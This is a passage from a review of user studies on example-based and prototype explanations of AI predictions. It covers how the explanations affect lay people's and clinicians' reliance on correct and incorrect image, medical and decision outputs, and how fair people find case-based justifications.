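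Unlike Chen and colleagues in their display for incomes and biographies, Casolin and colleagues deliberately left out the neighbours' true labels and the AI's predictions for them. A feature-based explanation contains nothing equivalent, and they wanted to compare styles with the same information. That is reasonable for an experiment on style, but the result is only weak evidence about displays that also show whether the AI was right about the neighbours.

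### Knowing what the AI will say

In a second part of the experiment, participants saw four new photographs with only the explanation and had to guess the AI's answers. If examples make an AI easier to understand, people who see them should guess better.

Similar images helped lay people catch AI errors in one situation. When the AI was wrong and both similar images showed the species it had named, people who saw them guessed the AI's answer more accurately than people who saw feature-based explanations, by 33.6 percentage points (give or take 21.0). When the AI was right but only one of the images showed the species it had named, people who saw the images did 29.1 points worse (give or take 23.9). Each combination was tested with a single photograph, so the choice of bird may have affected these results a good deal.

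A simple strategy would produce both results. If two neighbours are obviously the same species, a participant can assume that the AI named that species. This works well for predicting the AI but gives no reason to doubt it, and two matching neighbours look like agreement even when the answer is wrong. Casolin and colleagues themselves question whether the task measured understanding, since people could work out what the AI was predicting without knowing why. (A later section covers a bird study that varied whether the explanations were correct.)

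### Everyday objects and dog breeds

The same kind of display can help people judge an AI's labels on one set of pictures and hurt their judgment on another. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, recruited 320 lay people. Half judged labels for everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other half judged labels for dog breeds. The AI was ResNet-34, an image classifier that is right on about 73% of ImageNet photographs. Participants saw a photograph with the AI's label and confidence, and said whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the AI's predicted class.

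The AI had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the AI fail. Across all three kinds, participants who saw neighbours were right 76.1% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the label and confidence. On dogs, neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, a statistically significant loss. On ImageNet, neighbours were significantly better than GradCAM, a common heatmap method, but the paper reports no significant gain over the label and confidence alone.

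The figures for unaltered photographs show where the difference came from.

| What participants saw | ImageNet, right labels accepted | ImageNet, wrong labels rejected | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| With GradCAM heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| With three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

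Seeing similar images made people more likely to accept the AI's correct labels in both tasks. On ImageNet, it also made them slightly better at rejecting wrong labels. On dog images, however, people who saw similar images accepted 67% of the wrong labels, compared with 58% for those who didn't.

People's prior knowledge of the pictures probably explains this. In one ImageNet example, the AI called a bee-eater a lorikeet. The three neighbours were real lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so anybody could see the mismatch. When the AI confuses two dog breeds, the neighbours look almost exactly like the dog in the photograph, and only someone who knows the breeds would notice the error. Even on ImageNet, neighbours helped mainly with errors the AI had made with low confidence. People rejected 88.6% of these errors with neighbours and 78.6% without.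 For errors made with medium confidence, they did slightly worse with neighbours (55.0% against 59.2%).

The neighbours all came from the predicted class, so when the AI was wrong, users saw no examples of the dog's actual breed. A later section discusses showing neighbours from several probable classes.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also report a better result with neighbours on dogs. They weighted the unaltered photographs to match how common each type is in the full dataset, where the AI is mostly right. People shown neighbours then scored 82.9%, ahead of every other group and of a rule that accepts any label with a confidence of at least 50% (81.1%). But this gain came from accepting correct labels more often. The AI labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence, and people accepted 97.5% of those labels with neighbours and 86.7% without. That difference alone adds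 7.7 percentage points to the score. At every level of AI confidence, people shown neighbours caught fewer of the AI's errors than people without them.

Machine-learning researchers also did better with similar images than with heatmaps. Of 11 who judged ImageNet photographs, the six shown nearest-neighbour images averaged 76.7% accuracy and the five shown GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, although the groups were too small to prove much.

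### Marking the parts that match

One way to help a lay person see a mismatch is to show which parts of the two pictures the AI compared. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers for this purpose and tested them with 709 lay people. The classifier called CHM-Corr works as follows:

1. It finds the 50 training images whose embeddings are closest to that of the new photograph.
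2. It divides the photograph into a grid of 49 patches and finds the patch in each training image that corresponds to each of them.
3. It scores each training image by its five most similar pairs of patches, counting only patches that matter to the comparison.
4. It takes the 20 training images with the highest scores and answers with the most common class among them.

The display shows up to five of these images from the winning class, with the five matching patches marked in each. The neighbours therefore produce the answer, as in the plain nearest-neighbour classifier that the researchers also tested. A comparison group saw the answers of ResNet-50, an ordinary neural network, with no explanation.

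As in the 2021 study, participants judged whether the AI's label was right and could see the AI's confidence. Half of the labels were wrong. The table shows the results for birds. The first figure for plain neighbours can be calculated from the other two in its row.

| What participants saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
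| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with marked patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

When people saw similar images without marked patches, they again accepted more of the AI's labels, both right and wrong. They accepted two-thirds of the wrong labels even though the explanation was faithful, meaning that the AI had based its answer on the images shown. When patches of the images were marked, people rejected far more of the wrong labels but also a few more of the right ones.

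The groups judged different AIs that made different mistakes, so some of the gap between rows may come from the photographs. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also ran a cleaner comparison, showing another group CHM-Corr's neighbours with the marks hidden. That group's accuracy was 65.7%, four percentage points lower than with the marks, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that marking the patches helped people judge birds.

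The reason is less clear. The researchers suggest that comparing images patch by patch brings up a more varied set, which gives people more chances to notice a difference. They also suspect that people lose confidence when the marks fall on background such as sky, which is poor evidence for a species. In one case, the AI mistook one kind of flycatcher for another. All three people who saw marked patches rejected the label, while all four who saw plain neighbours accepted it.

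The marks made no significant difference on ImageNet, where people with no explanation did best (81.6%), ahead of those shown marked patches (77.2%) or plain neighbours (75.8%). This seems to contradict the 2021 result, in which neighbours did well on ImageNet. The earlier comparison deserves more weight on this point because all its participants judged the same AI. In the later one, different groups judged different AIs, and the confidence figure was a probability for ResNet-50 but the share of the 20 images that matched the prediction for the neighbour classifiers.

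Better error detection doesn't necessarily mean better decisions overall. In normal use these bird classifiers are right 83% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% in the experiment. If people reacted to right and wrong labels as they did in the experiment, they would judge about 87% of labels correctly with plain neighbours, 83% with no explanation and 81% with marked patches. The explanation that helped people catch the most errors would come last, because they judged right labels slightly less accurately with it and most labels are right. A developer would have to decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong label than to reject a right one. The two mistakes may be about equally bad in a birdwatching app, but accepting a wrong label is certainly worse in an app that identifies edible mushrooms.

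Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also report complementary performance when the AI's most confident labels are accepted automatically and people judge the rest. On ImageNet, this was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone when people saw marked patches, but the gain was the same when they saw no explanation. On birds, the gain averaged 0.02 points across the four systems.

### When the network itself reasons from prototypes

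Prototype networks already mark the parts that match, so one might expect them to do well. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021; not the team that developed MMD-critic) compared two of them, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with heatmaps from GradCAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. They ran 19 studies with a total of 950 crowdworkers, 50 in each.

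In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the right one. The researchers hid the species names so that participants would have to use the explanations. The results below are for birds.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right answer picked from four, AI right | Right answer picked from four, AI wrong |
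|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | Not tested |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, in which people shown an explanation tend to look for reasons to agree. That may be true, but the study can't show that explanations made people more trusting, because it had no group without them. With the names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge.

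The results of the first task mildly favour ProtoPNet. Its users believed right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5 points for GradCAM and 3 for ProtoTree. But BagNet did almost as well as ProtoPNet, so the advantage can't be attributed to prototypes in general.

GradCAM was clearly ahead in the four-way task when the AI was right, but this result is a poor guide to how well it helps people catch errors. When the AI was wrong, people with GradCAM picked the right species only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which of the four species the AI had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time. So they could often identify the AI's choice, but this leads to the right species only when the AI is correct. There are no four-way results for wrong predictions from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, so it is unknown whether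 prototypes would have done better.

Checking prototypes also took longer. The study lasted an average of 13.6 minutes with ProtoPNet and 6.9 with GradCAM, even though Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays. ProtoTree's users made only the last two decisions in a tree that can require ten. They scored 86.5% on practice questions about a simple decision tree, so they seem to have understood the format. They probably had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph.

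Participants' judgments of similarity bore little relation to the networks'. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The evidence for ProtoPNet is less conclusive than it looks. Kim and colleagues report correlations of -0.25 and -0.52 in the two tasks, neither of them significant, and treat a negative value as agreement. The reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are consistent with a test on only ten data points, which could easily miss a moderate relationship.

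Davoodi and colleagues object to several features of HIVE's design. They argue that fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people have no shared idea of what each point on the scale means. HIVE also grouped the prototypes by species and hid the similarity scores, although many prototype networks classify images by comparing scores across all their prototypes. It relied on rectangles produced by the networks, which can be misleading, and covered only two networks and one set of photographs.

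Their own experiments replaced the ratings with choices. Crowdworkers saw two matches at a time and could accept one, both or neither. Each match consisted of a prototype and the region of a new image that the network had matched to it. The photographs showed birds, cars, and several kinds of cat and dog. People accepted only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches and 35.0% of ProtoTree's. The best of the six prototype networks reached 43.0%. HIVE's conclusion about similarity therefore held when its critics redesigned the experiment and tested more networks and more kinds of picture.

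People could still follow how most of the networks reached an answer. When Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten strongest prototypes with their relative scores and a number for each class, participants predicted ProtoPNet's answer 96.0% of the time. The test included only images for which those ten prototypes were enough to produce the answer. Users can apparently add up the evidence correctly while finding most of it unconvincing. Participants in these experiments weren't asked whether the network's answer was right, so the results don't show whether people reject a wrong answer when a match is unconvincing or follow the total anyway.

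### Mushrooms, leaves and a racing car

Results for examples were more favorable in two studies of mushroom picking, where accepting a wrong label could be fatal in real life. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), participants who saw both feature-based and example-based explanations of the AI's predictions made better decisions than those who saw none, and their trust was more appropriate. Neither teaching people how the AI worked nor their knowledge of mushrooms or AI made a difference. But since the same people saw both kinds of explanation, the benefit may have come from either.

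*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested the explanations separately. It divided 501 people among different kinds, including GradCAM heatmaps, nearest neighbours, and concepts that parts of the network had learned to detect. Nearest neighbours improved decisions most. Casolin and colleagues, who summarise the study, add that nearest neighbours only helped people identify wrong advice, and that heatmaps had no significant effect. They found the opposite with birds.

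The effects varied between mushrooms. According to Humer and colleagues, explanations seemed to work particularly well when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one. This fits the contrast between lorikeets and dog breeds, and it suggests that an average over all pictures can hide opposite effects. Similar images would look useful in a test with many visible mismatches but harmful in one with near-identical species. To predict the effect of examples in a new application, it therefore helps to look first at the mistakes the AI makes there and check whether a lay person could see them.

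In an earlier experiment, *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gave users more to compare. It tested 33 people in person on photographs of leaves from ten species, with a linear support vector machine that was right 71% of the time. To choose examples, a program linked each leaf to its nearest neighbours and followed the shortest paths from the new leaf until they reached another species. Users saw leaves of the predicted species and of the other species the paths reached, sometimes with leaves in between that showed a gradual transition. A close neighbour that looked much like the new leaf but belonged to another species could be a sign that the AI was wrong.

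People using these displays made much better decisions than either people or the AI alone. Their trust depended strongly on whether each example appeared as a photograph or as a rose chart, a circular diagram of measurements such as the leaf's elongation. Arranging the examples in a grid, a tree or a network had a moderate effect. Yang and colleagues warn that an explanation that is hard to understand can lead to inappropriate trust. The study shows that a display like this can work, but it had only 33 participants, and feedback on performance also changed their trust, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the examples themselves.

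In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) extended the question from AI that assigns labels to AI that chooses actions. They studied an agent that had learned to drive in a simple racing game. Their method automatically picks one typical situation for each action, such as accelerating or turning left, and the agent then chooses its actions by comparing the current situation with these prototypes. They showed 20 scenes to two groups of 25 people and asked how likely the car was to drive safely. One group saw the prototypes, and the other learned only that the car had trained on millions of simulations.

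The groups gave similar ratings to ten ordinary scenes, in which the car drove safely. In the other ten, new types of road and red obstacles caused it to fail. The group without prototypes tended to overestimate the car's safety in these scenes, while the group with prototypes rated it more accurately, probably because the prototypes showed people what kind of road the agent knew and so made unfamiliar roads stand out. Vamshi and Yang report no significance tests for these differences, and groups this small could differ by chance. The failures also came from visibly strange scenery, which is much easier to notice than an error in an ordinary-looking scene.

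### Liking an explanation and deciding well with it

People's preferences are a bad guide to which explanations will protect them from AI errors. In a 2020 study by Jeyakumar and colleagues, people strongly preferred ExMatchina's examples when comparing explanations for photographs. Four years later, Casolin and colleagues tested the same tool and found that participants kept fewer of their own correct answers when they saw its examples than when they saw no explanation. These results are compatible because the tasks were different. People choosing the better of two explanations for a prediction don't have to decide whether to accept it, and a very similar-looking example will seem like a good explanation even if the prediction is wrong.

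In 2020, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this gap directly in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*, using decisions about the fat content of meals in photographs. How much people said they trusted or preferred an explanation did not predict how well they decided with it. Neither did results from an artificial task of guessing what the AI would answer. Neighbours seemed helpful on the same kind of task in the second part of the bird experiment.

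Participants in HIVE were willing to give up some accuracy to get explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were, on average, 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. With the explanations they had just used, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. When Kim and colleagues told participants their scores, their ratings of how well they understood the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse.

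## What do similar cases do to clinicians' judgment?

There is little experimental support for the idea that clinicians, who know which differences between two patients matter, get more out of a similar case than lay people do. In the few experiments that test this, the AI's prediction usually changed clinicians' answers a good deal, while the extra effect of prototypes or similar cases was small, uncertain or impossible to isolate. In one study of six radiologists, prototypes seemed to make wrong predictions more convincing.

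The most useful comparison is between a prediction alone and the same prediction shown with similar cases. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, recommends testing whether clinicians decide better with explanations than with predictions alone. It counts only one study of prototype explanations with clinicians, although the study with six radiologists would be a second.

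### Dating a pregnancy from a picture

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each participant judged 65 images, from pregnancies of 13 to 42 weeks, in three stages. They worked first alone, then with an AI model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages.

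The model was an adapted ProtoPNet, the prototype network described earlier. ProtoPNet sorts images into classes, so the researchers divided the range of ages into 13 classes, most about two weeks wide, such as "18–20 weeks". They also removed the model's weaker connections, so that the four displayed prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%. The display marked regions of the new image and similar regions of training images.

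| | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The estimates reduced the clinicians' error by a third, which was statistically significant. The prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Of the changes between the last two columns, only the rise in confidence was significant.

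The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, less than the clinicians were with its help. Most of them would have been more accurate if they had simply copied its estimates.

The published test of the 1.4-day gain treats the two stages as if different clinicians had taken part in each. The paper also lists each clinician's change, and a paired calculation from those figures gives a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. So the prototypes could have helped the clinicians, made no difference or slightly hindered them.

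Another problem is that all participants saw the prototypes last, on their third time doing the task, so practice could explain both the smaller error and the higher confidence. A group that repeated the second stage without prototypes would have shown how much practice contributed.

### Measuring reliance on a number

RAIR and RSR, the measures from the first section, need answers that are either right or wrong. If a fetus is 31 weeks old, an estimate of 30 weeks doesn't fit either description well. Researchers often use weight of advice (WoA) for such tasks, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice:

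WoA = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a clinician first estimates 210 days, the model estimates 224, and the clinician then settles on 219. The clinician has moved 9 of the 14 days toward the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 9/14, or about 0.64, which is close to the average in the second stage. A value of 0 means the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. A negative value means they moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means they moved past it. Nicolson and colleagues excluded cases in which the first estimate was within a week of the model's, because the model's ranges span two weeks and they counted such estimates as already agreeing with it.

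Weight of advice doesn't show whether a clinician was right to move towards the model's estimate, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the error of the clinician's unaided estimate. They count reliance as appropriate when the clinician moves towards a model estimate that was closer to the truth than their own, or stays put or moves away when it wasn't. Moving towards a worse estimate is overreliance, and failing to move towards a better one is underreliance.

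This measure avoids having to decide how many days off an estimate must be before it is "wrong", but it can give odd results. Suppose the true age is 216 days, the clinician first estimates 210 and the model estimates 224. A clinician who then moves to 216 has the right answer but still counts as overreliant, because the model's estimate was further off than the clinician's first one. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to judge whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. The measure also treats a one-day shift towards the model's estimate the same as adopting that estimate completely.

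By this standard, about a third of the decisions were inappropriate, with or without prototypes. In the last stage, underreliance was significantly more common than overreliance. The clinicians' usual mistake was to ignore a model that was better than they were, so the study provides more evidence about underreliance than about catching AI errors.

### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

Six of the ten clinicians had a smaller error with prototypes than with estimates alone, and four had a larger one. The changes ranged from a 7.1-day decrease in error to a 4.6-day increase.

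Some of this came from how much each clinician deferred to the model. One clinician's answers fell within the model's range 49% of the time without prototypes and 98% of the time with them, and this person's error dropped by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician commented that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Because the model was so much more accurate than the clinicians, deferring to it more would probably reduce their error on its own. But deference can't explain all of the improvement, because a third clinician also improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the model only 37% of the time.

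Several participants couldn't see the resemblance they were supposed to use. One found that the marked regions often had nothing to do with the test image. Another didn't understand why some prototypes came from a completely different stage of pregnancy, probably because Nicolson and colleagues let each prototype count towards several ages, whereas ProtoPNet normally ties a prototype to one class. Sharing prototypes across ages makes sense because the fetal head grows gradually, but a clinician who is shown a much younger fetus as evidence has good reason to be puzzled.

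The format was also unfamiliar to sonographers, who normally date a pregnancy by measuring structures such as the circumference of the head and looking the result up on a growth chart. They aren't trained to do it by eye, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this difference from their usual practice lowered some participants' trust. By the end of the study, participants' comfort with the idea of using machine learning for this task in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

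Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose error had fallen (r = −0.74). In the image experiments in the previous section, by contrast, people's opinions of an explanation predicted its effect poorly. No factor the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted which clinicians would benefit. Both findings are uncertain because they rest on only ten people and a long list of candidate factors.

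### Similar skin lesions, with and without a verdict

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) reports a much larger experiment that compared similar cases with predictions. Its 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. They sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one of several kinds of support. Two of these came from the same small neural network. One showed the network's probability for each diagnosis, and the other showed similar images with known diagnoses.

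Probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Similar images produced no improvement.

The retrieval display showed 28 images, the four nearest for each of the seven diagnoses. Because every diagnosis had the same number of images, users had to study them to tell which diagnosis the network favoured. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities and 5.6 seconds with no help. They also enlarged fewer of the images as they went on. We would expect this from the effort account in the first section, since checking the explanation took about three times as long as making the diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues say that a different form of retrieval might still help.

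The study tested predictions and similar images only separately, so it can't show what similar images add to a prediction. In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers altered the probabilities on some images to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5% with the normal probabilities and a loss of 6.3% with the altered ones, and experts were misled too. The follow-up did not include similar images, so neither experiment shows whether they would protect users from a wrong prediction.

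Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, got a very different result with a simpler display. Nine readers, one experienced dermatologist and eight residents, each diagnosed 100 lesions. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same lesions again, this time seeing the six images most similar to each one, with their true labels. Mean accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. Readers mistook fewer other lesions, mostly ordinary moles, for melanoma (81, down from 171), and they missed fewer melanomas (14 of 64, down from 21).

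Readers didn't see a stated prediction in this study either, but the labels nearly amounted to one. The most common label among the six images was correct 89.2% of the time. A reader could have beaten the group's average by choosing that label without looking at the lesion, and only two readers did better than this method would have.

The labels were also informative because nearly 80% of the test images were ordinary moles, and the readers working alone had called far too many of them melanoma. Tschandl and colleagues, by contrast, used equal numbers of each diagnosis.

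Together, the two results suggest that the labels on the retrieved images had more effect than the images. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in their readers and networks, and Gassner and colleagues had no group that just repeated the task after a day. Showing readers six labels without the images would be an easy test.

Gassner and colleagues found that the readers corrected 224 wrong answers with the retrieved images and gave up only 20 right ones, and they take this as a sign that the tool doesn't mislead. But the readers had few chances to be misled, because the diagnosis that most of the retrieved images showed was wrong in only about 97 of 900 decisions. In 12 of the 20 lost answers, the readers switched to that majority diagnosis. If they were right at first in all 97 cases, they gave up one right answer in eight to follow the majority. The real share was probably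 higher, since they were right at first in only 62% of cases overall.

### A prototype beside a brain recording

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain of any prototype network in this group. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and intensive care units use it to watch for seizures and related patterns that can also harm the brain. The network sorts a recording into one of six categories by comparing its embedding with those of real recordings that serve as prototypes. Some prototypes represent a state between two patterns, because many recordings do not fit cleanly into one.

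Eight people completed the test, among them a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG specialists. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI assistance and once without. The order was random, which controls for practice better than a fixed order does. Mean accuracy was 47% without the AI and 71% with it, and all eight improved. They recognised 45% of seizures without the AI and 65% with it.

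The assistance was a bar chart of the network's predictions and one similar prototype, labelled with its pattern. Participants always saw both or neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The bar chart may account for nearly all of the combined effect, as the estimates did in the ultrasound study. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the interpretable design makes for effective collaboration between people and AI, but they would have got the same result if only the predictions had helped.

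The comparison is part of how the network decides, as in other prototype networks. But Barnett and colleagues concede that a clinician still has to guess which qualities of the recording, such as its amplitude, made the network treat it as similar to the prototype.

Their full interface, unlike the simplified test screen, shows how the experts voted on each prototype, for example 18 votes for one pattern and none for any other. The votes let a clinician see whether the prototype's own label is in doubt, which most displays of similar cases don't show.

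### When the prediction is wrong

None of these experiments shows clearly whether similar cases help a clinician reject bad advice. An online experiment in Ireland in 2022 came closer to testing this by deliberately including wrong advice. Its 25 participants, 19 of them obstetricians, estimated the risk that a pregnant woman would develop gestational diabetes. They then saw a support vector machine's prediction of "high risk" or "low risk", with one kind of explanation, and estimated again. The feature-based explanation showed how much each of five facts contributed to the prediction. The example-based explanation showed the most similar past patient who had the predicted outcome.

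The researchers treated the verdicts as estimates of 100% and 0%, so a participant who went from 40% to 70% after a "high risk" verdict had a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. More worryingly, it did not differ significantly between right and wrong verdicts with either kind. With examples, participants moved further towards the wrong verdicts than the right ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

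An example chosen this way always had the outcome the AI predicted, so it could hardly have warned anyone that the prediction might be wrong. One obstetrician objected that a single similar patient is weak evidence of another patient's risk and asked for a comparison with a large group. Such a comparison would help show whether the example was typical, and the loan table in the first section lacked one too. One participant preferred examples alone, 10 preferred the feature-based explanation, and 12 wanted both. Everyone who saw a prediction also saw an explanation, so the experiment compares the two explanations but can't show what either adds to the prediction.

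The study of six radiologists does make that comparison. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), Gallée, Lisson and colleagues tested Proto-Caps, a network that rates how likely a lung nodule is to be malignant. It first scores features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge is. Each feature has its own prototypes, and the network bases its rating on the nearest prototype for each feature. A radiologist can therefore see which feature of a prototype is supposed to match the nodule, which an ordinary similar case doesn't show.

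The radiologists judged 36 nodules. For 12 they saw only the network's rating, for another 12 they also saw the feature scores, and for the last 12 they saw the prototypes as well. The network was wrong about half the nodules in each set, far more often than in normal use, where its accuracy was 93%.

When the network was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, they were about as accurate with the feature scores as with the rating alone, but less accurate when prototypes were added. Their confidence in the wrong ratings also tended to rise as they saw more of the explanation. This is the clearest sign in these studies that prototypes can make clinicians more likely to accept an AI's mistake.

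This result is only suggestive, because each display came with different nodules, and the wrong ratings shown with prototypes may have been harder to spot for reasons unrelated to the prototypes. The radiologists also worked from flat images in a questionnaire, without the three-dimensional scans and patient histories they are used to, and Gallée and colleagues think this may have made them easier to influence. Five of the six radiologists said that the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes.

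The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment by Naiseh and colleagues with 41 practitioners who dealt with chemotherapy prescriptions. The practitioners found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than other explanations. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones. In earlier interviews by Naiseh's team, some clinicians skipped the explanations, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

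The other study, by Prinster and colleagues in 2024, compared explanations of AI advice on X-rays. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists who saw feature-based explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who saw prototypes. Greater receptiveness helps only when the advice is good, so the result doesn't show which type of explanation is safer.

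### How much a few clinicians can establish

The ultrasound study's ten clinicians were enough to show that the model's estimates helped, because that effect was large, but far too few to measure the effect of the prototypes. The gain of 1.4 days is about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes. If that is the true effect, a study of ten people would have only about a one in seven chance of finding it statistically significant. Raising that chance to four in five would take nearly 90 clinicians.

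*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) is relevant here for its sample size, not its style of explanation. Adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. The standardised effect was 0.29, about the same as in the ultrasound study, but with the larger sample it was significant (p = 0.013). Accuracy still fell for 20 of the dermatologists, while it rose for 34 and stayed the same for 22.

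A clinician who repeats a task won't make exactly the same errors, so a few of the ten sonographers and doctors might have done worse in the third stage even without prototypes. The results therefore don't show that the explanations harmed the four who did worse.

There is even less evidence on wrong advice. The Irish experiment had 25 judgments of a wrong verdict for each kind of explanation. The Proto-Caps study had 36 for each display, from six radiologists looking at six nodules, so one misleading nodule could have changed the result. More cases per reader would fix that weakness, but six radiologists from one hospital would still be a poor sample of the profession.

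All these experiments also tested people who were new to the tool. The dermatologists and other raters in the 2020 study were already opening fewer of the similar images after a few dozen cases, so even if the display helps at first, users may stop looking at it within weeks.

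## How do people react when another person's case justifies a decision about them?

People sometimes rate a decision as less fair when the justification is another person's case, but the evidence is limited. In one experiment, the effect mostly disappeared when participants saw only one style of explanation. Unlike the users in earlier sections, who could reject the AI's advice, a refused applicant can only accept the decision or challenge it. It matters to the applicant whether the similar case is a fair reason and whether it gives them anything to challenge.

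Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) invented a typical example for *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. A car insurer's computer denies its cheapest premium to Sarah, who is 35, has driven for 17 years, drives 800 miles a month and does 20% of her driving at night. The insurer tells her about a similar customer, Claire, who was 38, had driven for 18 years, drove 850 miles a month and made 25% of her trips at night. Claire had an accident the following year.

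A list of factors would encourage Sarah to question the rule, for example whether night driving deserves so much weight, whereas Claire's case encourages her to argue about Claire, who drove more than she did and more often at night. Sarah could also object that the insurer doesn't say who caused Claire's accident, when her own only accident was not her fault. These objections are reasonable, but the insurer could accept them all without changing the price, because it came from a model trained on data from thousands of drivers.

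### Four refusals, four explanations

Binns and colleagues compared cases like Claire's with importance scores, counterfactuals and group statistics (such as the share of women who had their accounts frozen). Their scenarios covered loans, car insurance, promotions, frozen bank accounts and overbooked flights, and all ended badly for the person concerned. Participants rated, among other things, whether the factors were appropriate, the process was fair and the outcome was deserved.

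In one online study, 325 people were split into five equal groups. Each group saw 12 decisions, with either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. Style made little difference, except to how fair people found the process for loans (p = 0.046) and how appropriate they found the factors (p = 0.001).

In the other online study, 65 people read about applicants turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained its decisions in a different style. This time, the style clearly affected participants' judgments. When the explanation was a similar case rather than a counterfactual, they rated the process as less fair and the factors as less appropriate, and for loans they also thought the outcome was less deserved. They only occasionally rated the similar case worse than the other two styles.

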